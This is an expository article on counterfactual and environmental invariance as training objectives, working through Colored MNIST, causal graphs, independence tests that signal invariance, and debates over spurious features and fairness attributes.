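# Counterfactual Invariance and Environmental Invariance as Training Objectives for Robust Prediction

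## Why predictors fail when correlations change

Counterfactual invariance and environmental invariance are two requirements that machine-learning researchers place on a predictor, a function f(X) that guesses a label Y from an input X. A predictor trained on past data relies on whatever correlations lower its error on that data, and some of those correlations vanish or reverse where people later use it. Both requirements address this problem, and researchers build either one into the training objective, the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises.

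*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment about photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

The link between cows and grass is usually called a spurious correlation, a term with two senses. For Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) use the term for a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. An analyst may want to exclude even a perfectly stable correlation, which would be spurious only in the second sense. In that sense, the unwanted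 property is called the attribute, Z.

### Prediction from observed data

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n examples and a loss function ℓ that scores each wrong guess, ERM picks the function with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This average estimates the risk, the expected loss on a fresh example. The estimate is reliable only if the fresh example comes from the same distribution as the training examples. The formula doesn't distinguish a cow's outline from the grass under it, because it measures only the loss.

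Data often come from several sources, such as hospitals, websites or countries. Each source is an environment e with its own distribution and so its own risk, $R^e(f)$. ERM pools the training environments and minimises the average risk. A user who does not know where the predictor will be used may care more about the worst case. The goal is then to find the f that minimises $\max_e R^e(f)$, where e runs over all possible environments, including those that supplied no data. Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal this way, as does *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020). Nobody can compute that maximum directly, so researchers look for another condition to impose on the training data.

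Which features a predictor should use also depends on which environments count as possible. Koyama and Yamaguchi illustrate this with animal photographs. If all photos are taken in the animals' natural habitats, the background always carries extra information about the species, and a predictor that ignores it loses accuracy with no benefit. If the set of environments includes one so dark that every photo is black, no feature of the image can predict the species in every environment.

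The common practice of shuffling data makes the differences between environments hard to see. The NIST collection of handwriting came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the MNIST dataset shuffled this data so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys information about which correlations are stable across writers.

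### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small dataset, Colored MNIST, on which ERM has to fail. They give images of the digits 0 to 4 a preliminary label of 0 and images of 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1, then flip each label with probability 0.25 to get the final label Y. Next, they flip Y with probability p to get a colour bit Z, and colour the digit red if Z = 1 and green if Z = 0. Only p differs between environments. It is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

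At p = 0 colour matches the label perfectly, at p = 0.5 it carries no information, and above 0.5 the correlation reverses. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses this design and adds rotated digits, so that environments differ in two ways.

Two simple rules are available to a predictor. One guesses the label from the colour, the other from the shape, meaning the half of the digits to which the image belongs. Their accuracies follow from the coins, if the two training environments are of equal size:

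| Rule | Training, p = 0.1 | Training, p = 0.2 | Pooled training data | Test, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Guess from shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A predictor could of course use both. The second coin looks only at Y and never at the digit, so shape and colour are independent given the label, and their evidence multiplies. Take an image whose colour points to label 1 and whose shape points to label 0. With the two labels about equally common, the odds in favour of label 1 in the pooled training data are

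$$\frac{0.85}{0.15}\times\frac{0.25}{0.75}\approx 1.9,$$

a probability of about 65%. Where shape and colour agree, the odds are 17 to 1, or about 94%. So the shape alters the predictor's confidence and never its guess. The best accuracy that any function of the image can reach on fresh pooled data is 85%, and the colour rule already reaches it. A larger network or a million more images from the same two environments would change nothing.

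At test time, the guess is right 10% of the time, well below chance. The ideal ERM predictor is also overconfident. On test images where shape and colour agree, it assigns 94% probability to its prediction but is right in only a quarter of cases.

Trained networks nearly match this calculation. Over ten runs, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy for ERM in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment; Koyama and Yamaguchi got 17.2% at test in their own run. Because its training accuracy is above 85%, the network must have memorised some of the random label flips. Its 17.1% test accuracy means that it departs from the colour rule on at least 7% of the test images. It still relies mainly on colour. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) plots the features that ERM learned on this task, and they form two clusters, one for each colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also tested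 a network that sees only grey images, which scored 73.0% at test, close to the 75% ceiling that the first coin sets. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a worst-case error of about 0.25 for a classifier that ignores colour.

ERM's failure on Colored MNIST depends on the label noise. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would predict it with 85% accuracy, so ERM with enough data would learn to use shape. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that networks can go wrong even then if data are scarce, because spurious features are often easier to detect than the intended ones. Colored MNIST does not test this, because its designers chose the numbers so that colour predicts the label better than shape in training. It proves that ERM can fail badly, but it does not show how often spurious features are the better predictors in real training data.

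### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Nothing in the pooled training data marks colour as the feature to drop. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, puts the point generally: a probability distribution carries no information about how it would itself change if conditions changed. The joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not reveal whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. That knowledge has to come from causal assumptions, and a structural causal model is a way of writing them down. It has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. For Colored MNIST:

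$$Y \leftarrow \text{shape} \oplus N_Y, \qquad Z \leftarrow Y \oplus N_Z, \qquad X \leftarrow \text{paint}(\text{digit}, Z)$$

The noise terms $N_Y$ and $N_Z$ are the two coins, equal to 1 with probability 0.25 and p respectively. The symbol ⊕ flips the bit on its left when the coin shows 1. The left-pointing arrows are one-way assignments. A causal graph shows only an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here shape → Y → Z. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) gives the same order, from image to label to colour.

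An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Moving p from 0.1 to 0.9 is an intervention on the equation for Z, so the three environments are one model under three interventions. Another intervention sets Z to 1 for every image, which makes every digit red and removes the arrow from Y to Z. Pearl writes this as do(Z = 1), and it differs from observing that a digit is red. In the pooled training data, 85% of red digits have label 1, but if we color every digit red, about half have label 1, because changing a digit's color does not change its label.

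A linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how an intervention can cause large errors in a fitted predictor. Let $X_1$ be Gaussian noise with variance σ², let Y be $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be Y plus independent noise of variance 1. The graph is again a chain, $X_1$ → Y → $X_2$. Least squares on both inputs gives $X_1$ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and $X_2$ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10 these are 0.09 and 0.91, and with σ² = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95, so the predictor relies even more on $X_2$, the effect of Y, in the noisier environment. If an intervention sets $X_2$ to one million, Y does not change, but the predictor fitted at σ² = 10 misses it by about 900,000. A regression on $X_1$ alone has weight 1 in every environment, and the intervention does not affect its predictions.

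Counterfactuals require more than interventions do because they concern one particular case, given what actually happened in it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. The interventional effect of calling tails instead of heads is zero, since both calls win equally often. The counterfactual effect is $10,000, because your loss shows that the coin fell tails, so calling tails on that same flip would have won. With a structural model, one can apply this reasoning by inferring the noise terms from what happened, holding them fixed, changing the equation in question, and recomputing the outcome.

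X(z) denotes the input that would have arisen had the attribute been z and all else the same. If X is a red 7, X(green) is the same 7, in the same handwriting, in green. In Colored MNIST, we can produce X(green) by rerunning the step that colors the digit. Ordinary data have no such step, so we cannot obtain, for example, the review that a disappointed customer would have written had she liked the shoes. Wang and colleagues point out that, in general, we observe only one of each unit's potential outcomes. Even a randomised experiment leaves many counterfactual quantities undetermined, because they depend on how the outcomes that occurred are related to those that did not.

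### Confounding, selection and how to read a graph

In Colored MNIST, the label causes the colour. Often, however, an attribute and a label are correlated even though neither causes the other. Veitch and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens.

Confounding is association through an unobserved common cause. Suppose book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers and also give more "helpful" votes. Positive sentiment and helpfulness are then correlated across the site, but the correlation weakens when the mix of products changes. Pearl argues that no statistical test can detect confounding without some causal assumption.

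Selection creates an association between two variables when inclusion in the sample depends on both. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose half of all horror films and half of all romantic comedies are excellent, and every romantic comedy gets at least 100 reviews, but only the excellent horror films do. In the sample, every horror film is excellent, but only half of the romantic comedies are. A predictor trained on this sample would learn to associate horror with excellence and would misjudge the films the cut-off removed.

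A causal graph shows which variables such processes make dependent. Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C, written A ⊥ B | C, if P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C). This means that once C is known, A gives no further information about B. Three small patterns are enough to work out the dependencies in any causal graph.

- In a chain, A → C → B, the ends are usually dependent, and fixing the middle separates them. Shape → Y → Z is a chain. Shape and colour match in 67.5% of the pooled training images (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15), but among images with label 1 the share of red ones is 85% whatever the digit.
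- In a fork, A ← C → B, the common cause makes A and B dependent, and fixing it separates them. Within books alone, or within clothing alone, the link between sentiment and helpfulness disappears if product type was its only source.
- A collider, A → C ← B, works the other way round. A and B are independent until someone fixes C, or an effect of C, and then they usually become dependent. Genre and quality both influence inclusion in the film dataset, and looking only at included films links them.

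In a larger graph, we check every path between the two variables, regardless of the direction of its arrows. A path is blocked if we fix the middle variable of a chain or fork on it, or if it contains a collider and we fix neither the collider nor any of its effects. If every path is blocked, the model implies that the two variables are independent given the fixed variables, and we can test this with data on them.

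The test cannot distinguish a chain from a fork, because both imply the same independence. The models shape → Y → Z and shape ← Y → Z therefore fit the Colored MNIST data equally well. They differ only in their predictions about interventions. If someone changed the label by hand, the digit's shape would change under the second model but not under the first. The researcher has to supply the direction of the arrows from knowledge of how the data came about.

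### Two kinds of comparison

Counterfactual invariance requires a predictor to make the same guess when an attribute changes within a single example, such as when the red 7 is repainted green. Researchers have to name colour as the attribute and, where repainting is impossible, record it, but as Veitch and colleagues point out, data from one environment are enough. Environmental invariance compares whole datasets. The colour rule is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, while the shape rule is right 75% of the time in both. That contrast is a reason to drop colour even if nobody has recorded it. The comparison needs at least two environments in which the unwanted correlation differs. Shuffling the two training sets together makes this comparison impossible but does not change the result of the repainting test.

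## What counterfactual invariance requires

The repainting test on the red 7 has a general form. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } z, z'.$$

"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions with probability zero. The condition does not require accuracy. A predictor that gives every input the same answer is invariant, so in practice researchers want the invariant predictor with the lowest loss.

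The definition formalizes what practitioners call stress testing. For example, they change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and check whether the predicted sentiment changes. Each edit is an attempt to produce a pair X(z), X(z').

In X(z), "all else the same" means that the other causes of the input stay fixed, though the rest of the text can change. If Z is a reviewer's sentiment and enthusiasm makes people write more, X(enthusiastic) has more words as well as warmer adjectives. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower counterfactual to study reward models, which score the answers of language models. Its two versions of an answer differ only in the attribute, so changing the sentiment doesn't change the length. A predictor that relies on length could pass this narrower test and fail the wider one. Veitch and colleagues' sentiment test on product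 reviews is also narrow, because it swaps positive and negative adjectives but keeps the sentence structure.

Even the narrow version is hard to produce for text. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite texts to change one attribute, it nearly always corrected typos as well. When they reversed the sentiment of a set of answers and then reversed it back, the reward scores did not return to their original distribution. One film review calls the film ridiculous and dismisses anyone who praises the acting, while GPT-4o's rewrite calls the film amazing and dismisses anyone who calls the acting terrible. It is unclear whether the rewrite should have changed the imagined opponents' opinion too, and Reber and colleagues regard some such ambiguity as unavoidable. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that makes a text more formal but also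 changes its punctuation and emotional intensity. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) averages over all possible variations of the rest of the text instead of holding it fixed, which works only if the rest is approximated well.

### Three parts of the input

A review has a topic, a tone, a level of detail and many other properties that nobody has labelled. Veitch and colleagues avoid listing them. They divide the input only by its causal relations to the attribute and the label:

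- $X_Z^\perp$ is the part that the attribute does not affect.
- $X_Y^\perp$ is the part that has no causal link to the label, though the attribute may affect it.
- $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ is the part that the attribute affects and that also has a causal link to the label.

Whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text depends on the task. In one example, Y is the number of "helpful" votes for a product review and Z is the review's sentiment. People vote after reading, so the text causes the label, and prediction is in the causal direction. In another example, Y is the star rating of a film review and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the text, and prediction is in the anti-causal direction. The direction is often debatable. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that a writer may have had the label in mind,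 but an annotator may also have arrived at it by reading the text.

| Part | Helpfulness from text (causal) | Star rating from text (anti-causal) |
|---|---|---|
| $X_Z^\perp$ | Topic, if sentiment does not influence it | Praise and complaint that reviewers word alike in every genre |
| $X_Y^\perp$ | Cheerful or gloomy wording that does not sway voters | Plot words that only reveal the genre |
| $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ | Detail that enthusiasm adds and readers find useful | Words that depend on both genre and opinion, such as "terrifying" as praise for a horror film |

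ERM often uses $X_Y^\perp$ even though it has no causal link to the label. Gloomy wording indicates the sentiment, which predicts the votes if confounding or selection has linked the two. In the anti-causal case, $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ adds a further dependence because it is a collider. Suppose Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres. Genre then predicts the rating among reviews that mention him, even if it doesn't across all films.

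Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^\perp, Z.$$

Once we know the attribute and the part of the input it does not affect, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. Colored MNIST meets this condition because the drawing and the colour together determine the whole image.

Counterfactual invariance to sentiment can reduce accuracy when enthusiasm leads reviewers to write more. If readers value detail, the longer of two reviews with the same topic and sentiment will probably get more votes, so length still carries information about the label. An invariant predictor must ignore length anyway, because sentiment affects it. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which routes from attribute to label are spurious. A shop that wants to show its most useful reviews first has little reason to ignore detail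 just because enthusiasm produced it, so full invariance to sentiment is the wrong requirement for that shop.

### What an invariant predictor can use

Veitch and colleagues show in a lemma that f is counterfactually invariant if and only if f(X) is a function of $X_Z^\perp$ alone. They prove that a variable $X_Z^\perp$ with this property exists whenever Z is discrete, as genre is. For a continuous attribute, such as age, the proof requires a technical condition on the collection of all the inputs X(z).

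The reasoning is simplest when there are finitely many possible inputs, because we can then draw a line between any two that could be versions of the same example. An invariant predictor must give the same output for any two inputs joined by a line, and therefore for all inputs connected by a chain of lines. $X_Z^\perp$ records which connected group an input belongs to. In Colored MNIST, each group consists of the red and green versions of one drawing, so the group identifies the drawing.

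The groups can become very large. Suppose enthusiasm adds exactly 50 words to any review. A review of 100 words is then connected to one of 150, which is connected to one of 200, and so the only information about length the predictor can use is the remainder after division by 50. Now suppose enthusiasm sometimes adds 50 words and sometimes 51. Reviews of 150 and 151 words are both connected to a review of 100 words, and the same holds at every other length, so the predictor can't use length at all.

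*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that in almost all discrete causal models, an invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect, directly or indirectly. In those models, if Z affects every variable, the only invariant functions are constants. The paper also gives an exception, in which a variable is 0 or 1 when Z = 0 and goes up by exactly 2 when Z = 1. Z affects the variable but never changes whether it is odd or even, so a predictor can use that and stay invariant.

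"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible settings of the model's probabilities. They can still be common in practice. Colored MNIST is an exception by design if we treat the whole image as one variable, because the program that colours the digits never redraws them. If we treat drawing and colour as two variables, it is not an exception, since colour does not affect the drawing. The result is more worrying for text that people write, because nothing guarantees that a change of mood leaves some property of every review exactly the same.

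### Similar requirements

A weaker requirement is that the distribution of predictions stay the same under intervention:

$$P(f(X) \mid do(Z=z)) = P(f(X) \mid do(Z=z')).$$

Fawkes and Evans use an example with two coins to distinguish this from counterfactual invariance, and a similar example works for Colored MNIST. Suppose half of the digits are low (0 to 4) and half are high, and f predicts 1 for red low digits and green high digits, and 0 for the rest. If we color every image red, f predicts 1 for the low half. If we color every image green, it predicts 1 for the high half. The distribution of predictions is the same in both cases, but switching the color flips the prediction for every image.

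Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, define counterfactual invariance itself through distributions. They require the predictions to have the same distribution under different values of the attribute, among all cases that match some set of observations. With no observations to match, their definition reduces to the equation above. Fawkes and Evans show that a distributional definition is equivalent to Veitch and colleagues' definition if the observations include the attribute and the predictor's whole input.

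Robustness to adversarial perturbations requires f to give nearly the same output for every input within a small distance of x, because an attacker may add carefully chosen noise. Counterfactual invariance requires the output to stay the same when a particular attribute changes, however much that alters the input. Changing a digit's colour alters every inked pixel, so a classifier could resist all faint noise and still rely on colour. The two requirements overlap where changing an attribute alters very little of the input. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report that a model for detecting toxic comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They regard such word substitutions as a special class of adversarial examples.

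Ordinary data augmentation adds copies of the training examples altered by a known transformation, such as scaling or rotating an image. Quinzan and colleagues contrast this with asking whether a model would have classified a truck correctly had it been winter instead of summer. Winter would change the light, the ground and perhaps the road the truck was on, and no fixed operation on the pixels reproduces all of that. Augmentation helps with counterfactual invariance only when the edit matches the intervention, as recolouring does in Colored MNIST. Word swaps often don't match it. Garg and colleagues pair "Christians go to church" with "Jews go to temple", but swapping only the religious group gives "Jews go to church". Even with perfect counterfactual copies, augmentation encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it.

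### When the attribute changes the right answer

Counterfactual invariance is a condition on the predicted label, but we judge which edits should leave the prediction unchanged by whether they change the true label. We expect the same prediction for Mexican and Indian food because the correct label is the same. Correlations in the data do not reveal whether an edit changes the correct label. Eisenstein, who co-wrote the original definition, shows this with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive because the reviewers like pizza. The word "pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the correct label. Now suppose that "is delicious", "isn't disappointing", "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious" are equally common. Half of the sentences with "isn't" are positive, as are half of those with "delicious", so neither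 word predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses the correct label. Eisenstein concludes that defining a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the subject.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the MNLI dataset, second sentences with a negation word are much more often contradictions, and Veitch and colleagues take the presence of such a word as Z. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that negation words are necessary for the right answer. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a differential that compounds to a hefty sum, and the second contradicts it by saying "The differential will not grow". Without "not", the first sentence entails the second, so a predictor that gives both versions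 the same label must get at least one wrong.

Veitch and colleagues can answer this objection because they treat the negation word as a proxy for something unobserved, the author's intention to use negation. Annotators received the label before writing the second sentence, so one who had to write a contradiction but did not want to use negation might have written "The differential will shrink", which is still a contradiction. On this reading, a predictor may use "not" to work out what the sentence means, and it violates invariance only if it guesses "contradiction" whenever the word appears. Joshi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because in their causal model the words cause the label. The two groups therefore disagree about the causal direction and about what Z stands for.

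The distinction matters in practice because a training method may remove too much. Joshi and colleagues erased two features from a language model's internal representation. Erasing an artificial "!!" at the end of sentences barely affected accuracy. Erasing word overlap between the two sentences, which they also class as necessary, greatly reduced accuracy on the minority group, where they measured it. Predictions can be invariant to a feature without the feature being deleted from the representation, so the experiment shows the risk of enforcing invariance too crudely but doesn't test the definition.

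Necessary features are also hard to stress-test, because changing them should change the prediction. Researchers instead collect examples that share the feature but differ in label, and the result depends on how they collect them. For example, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on one test set of sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, and 93.6% on another.

In some tasks, the prediction should depend on the attribute. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult on internet forums, and requiring equal toxicity scores for both could harm the people the first phrase insults. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected fewer of them among comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, so they focused their evaluation on those comments and, in one version of their method, enforced equal scores only for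 them.

### Attributes with no clear intervention

For some attributes, it is unclear what X(z) would be. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the claim that a bank would have accepted a loan applicant, Nora, had she not been Latina. To evaluate this claim, we have to imagine a Nora of another race who is otherwise the same person. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that this may presuppose an incoherent idea of race, and that different choices about what to keep the same can lead to contradictory verdicts.

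Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, trace the problem to the causal graph. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. A standard graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department and treats the two as separate mechanisms, so that we can change one without changing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If they are right, removing those supposed effects also changes the attribute.

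Pearl and others hold that a cause can be real even if nobody can manipulate it, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge. This answers the practical worry that no experimenter can assign people a sex, but it does not settle which of a person's other features should change when their sex does. The requirement f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) has no definite meaning until someone decides this. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the question as heavily debated. If nearly everything in an application file counts as an effect of the applicant's sex, the result from Fawkes and Evans suggests that little more than a constant prediction will be invariant.

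Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by intervening on words instead of people. Replacing one identity term with another in a comment is a well-defined operation, however one defines race or sex. The resulting guarantee covers only the terms on their list, so a model can still respond to other signals correlated with an identity.

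## How a causal graph yields a test on observed data

Nobody can check f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) directly when each example comes with only one value of the attribute, but a causal graph offers an indirect route. A counterfactually invariant predictor is a function of $X_Z^\perp$, the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. If the graph implies that $X_Z^\perp$ is independent of Z, then every function of $X_Z^\perp$ is independent of Z too. The same holds for independence given the label. An analyst who has recorded Z, Y and the predictor's outputs can test for such an independence in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues call the condition a signature of counterfactual invariance, and they prove that the signature depends on the graph:

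| Direction | Source of the link between Y and Z | Further assumption | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding, selection or both | None | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Causal | Confounding only | None | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Causal | Selection only | Purely spurious association | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The marginal test compares predictions across values of Z in the whole dataset, and the conditional test makes the same comparison among examples with the same label.

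### Following the paths

To derive a signature, we list the paths between $X_Z^\perp$ and Z and check which are blocked.

Take the helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label. Arrows run from $X_Z^\perp$ and $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ to Y, and from Z to $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ and $X_Y^\perp$. Suppose that a confounder U, such as the product type, influences both the sentiment and the votes. Two paths connect $X_Z^\perp$ with Z:

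$$X_Z^\perp \to Y \leftarrow U \to Z, \qquad X_Z^\perp \to Y \leftarrow X_{Y\wedge Z} \leftarrow Z.$$

Y, a review's helpfulness, is a collider on both paths between the review's topic and its sentiment, so both paths are blocked unless we condition on Y. Across all reviews, topic is therefore independent of sentiment, and so is any prediction based on topic alone. Looking only at helpful reviews opens both paths, which can make topic and sentiment dependent. For example, a helpful review on a dull topic probably got its votes for some other reason, perhaps because it reviews a book, and book reviews tend to be cheerful.

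Now suppose there is no confounder, but inclusion in the sample, S, depends on both the votes and the sentiment. This adds the path

$$X_Z^\perp \to Y \to S \leftarrow Z.$$

Sampling has fixed the collider S, so the path through S is open and the marginal test no longer works. Fixing Y closes this path, because Y is the middle of a chain on it, but leaves the path through $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ open, because Y is a collider there. The assumption of a purely spurious association is meant to remove that second path. If the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once we know $X_Z^\perp$ and Z, then normally $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ has no arrow into Y. The exception is when Z completely determines $X_{Y\wedge Z}$. The formula would then hold even with the arrow in place, and the conditional signature could fail. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*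 (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) also describes the assumption in words, as the requirement that intervening on the attribute does not change the label, which excludes this exception.

In the anti-causal graph, the arrows between the label and the text point the other way. For star ratings and genre, the paths are

$$X_Z^\perp \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \to Z, \quad X_Z^\perp \leftarrow Y \to S \leftarrow Z, \quad X_Z^\perp \leftarrow Y \to X_{Y\wedge Z} \leftarrow Z.$$

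Every path from $X_Z^\perp$ goes through Y, which is never a collider because it always has an arrow into $X_Z^\perp$. Conditioning on Y therefore blocks every path. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the association comes from confounding or selection, or whether it is purely spurious. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) uses the same conditional test for anti-causal graphs in which the label also causes the attribute.

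The table has no row for the causal direction with both confounding and selection. In that case, fixing Y closes the selection path but opens the confounding path, so neither test works. An analyst who has recorded the confounder can fix it along with Y, for example by comparing cheerful and gloomy reviews only among helpful reviews of books. This test again requires the association to be purely spurious.

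All three signatures also assume that nothing else links $X_Z^\perp$ with Z. If the product type influences the topic as well as the sentiment, topic and sentiment are correlated, and a predictor that uses only the topic fails the marginal test even though it is invariant. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method would discard too much information in this case. A more general result from Fawkes and Evans helps if the common cause is on record. They prove that the output of an invariant predictor is independent of Z given any valid adjustment set, a set of variables S for which

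$$P(f(X(z))) = \sum_s P(f(X) \mid S=s, Z=z)\,P(S=s).$$

Comparing examples within each level of S and then averaging over the levels gives the effect of intervening on Z. For example, if product type is the only common cause of topic and sentiment, the analyst can run the test separately for books and for clothing. The proof also does not require Z to be discrete.

### The test on Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST the label causes the colour, which none of the three rows covers exactly, but the same reasoning applies. The only path is shape → Y → Z, and fixing Y blocks it. The reversed model, shape ← Y → Z, leads to the same conditional test. The table gives the share of red and green digits for which three predictors output 1 in the pooled training data:

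| Predictor | All digits, red / green | Label 1, red / green | Label 0, red / green | Effect of repainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 67.5% / 32.5% | 75% / 75% | 25% / 25% | Output never changes |
| Colour rule | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | Output always changes |
| 1 if shape and colour disagree | 32.5% / 32.5% | 25% / 75% | 75% / 25% | Output always changes |

The shape rule fails the marginal test because red digits mostly have label 1, and digits with label 1 are mostly high. Among digits with the same label, the difference between the colours disappears, so the rule passes the conditional test. An analyst who used the marginal test here would reject the invariant shape rule and accept the disagreement rule, which is not invariant.

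No invariant predictor that passes the marginal test on these data is useful. Let a and b be the shares of high and low digits for which an invariant predictor outputs 1. Because colour depends on the drawing only through its shape, the predictor outputs 1 for 0.675a + 0.325b of the red digits and 0.325a + 0.675b of the green ones. The marginal test requires these shares to be equal, which happens only if a = b, and then the output carries no information about the label. Veitch and colleagues note that the two conditions are generally incompatible, so the choice of test also matters when researchers turn it into a training penalty.

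### What passing the test leaves open

Satisfying the signature is necessary for a predictor to be invariant, but not sufficient. Suppose the program that colours the digits also tosses a fair coin N for each image and paints one corner pixel black or white to record the result. Let the predictor output Z ⊕ N, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. It outputs 1 for half of the digits of either colour, whatever the label, so it passes both the marginal and the conditional test. But it is not invariant, because repainting a digit changes Z and does not change N, so the prediction always flips.

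Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts any bound on how often an intervention on Z changes a prediction. For example, if colour and output are each coded as 0 or 1, the predictor can respond to the colour of a given image in four ways: it can always output 0, always output 1, copy the colour, or reverse it. We can learn only how often it outputs 1 for each colour from observed data. If that is 50% for both, the predictor might always output 0 on half of the images and always output 1 on the rest, so that changing the colour never changes a prediction. It might instead copy the colour on half of the images and reverse it on the rest, so that changing the colour always changes the prediction. Any mixture of the two would give the same data.

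The same calculation uses the output rates to bound how many outputs repainting can change. If a predictor outputs 1 for only 10% of the images of each colour, and colour is independent of everything else in the image, repainting can change at most 20% of its outputs. For the shape rule, the rates of 75% and 25% within labels are compatible with repainting changing anywhere from none to half of the outputs. We know that repainting changes none of the shape rule's outputs because we know how the rule works.

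Fawkes and Evans also prove that among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, those with exact counterfactual invariance have measure zero. This result is less serious than the missing bound, because exact invariance is so strict that a predictor fails it by changing its output in one case in a million. Without a bound, passing the test doesn't guarantee even approximate invariance.

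Ordinary training would have no reason to produce the coin predictor, which is right only half the time. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives an example that could be useful for prediction. Applied to reviews, the predictor would take the length X, subtract the average length for reviews with the same sentiment, and divide by their standard deviation:

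$$\hat Y = \frac{X - \mu_Z}{\sigma_Z}.$$

If lengths are normally distributed within each sentiment, this score has the same distribution for cheerful and gloomy reviews but still distinguishes long reviews from short ones. It is counterfactually invariant only if each review would keep its relative position when its sentiment changed. Let ρ be the correlation between the length a review would have if cheerful and the length it would have if gloomy. The score is invariant when ρ = 1, but when ρ = 0.5, a gloomy review that scores 2 would score 1 on average if it were cheerful, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Even an experiment that assigned sentiments at random would not reveal ρ.

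Veitch and colleagues mention two further ways a predictor can pass the test without being counterfactually invariant. First, the training data may lack some values of Z. If Z is a color and the data contain only red and green, a predictor that ignores the difference between them could still react to blue. Second, the graph may omit a common cause of Z and X. Suppose enthusiasm makes people write longer reviews, but enthusiastic reviewers mostly use their phones, on which people write less. If the two effects cancel, length is independent of enthusiasm in the data, even though making a given reviewer more enthusiastic would still lengthen the review.

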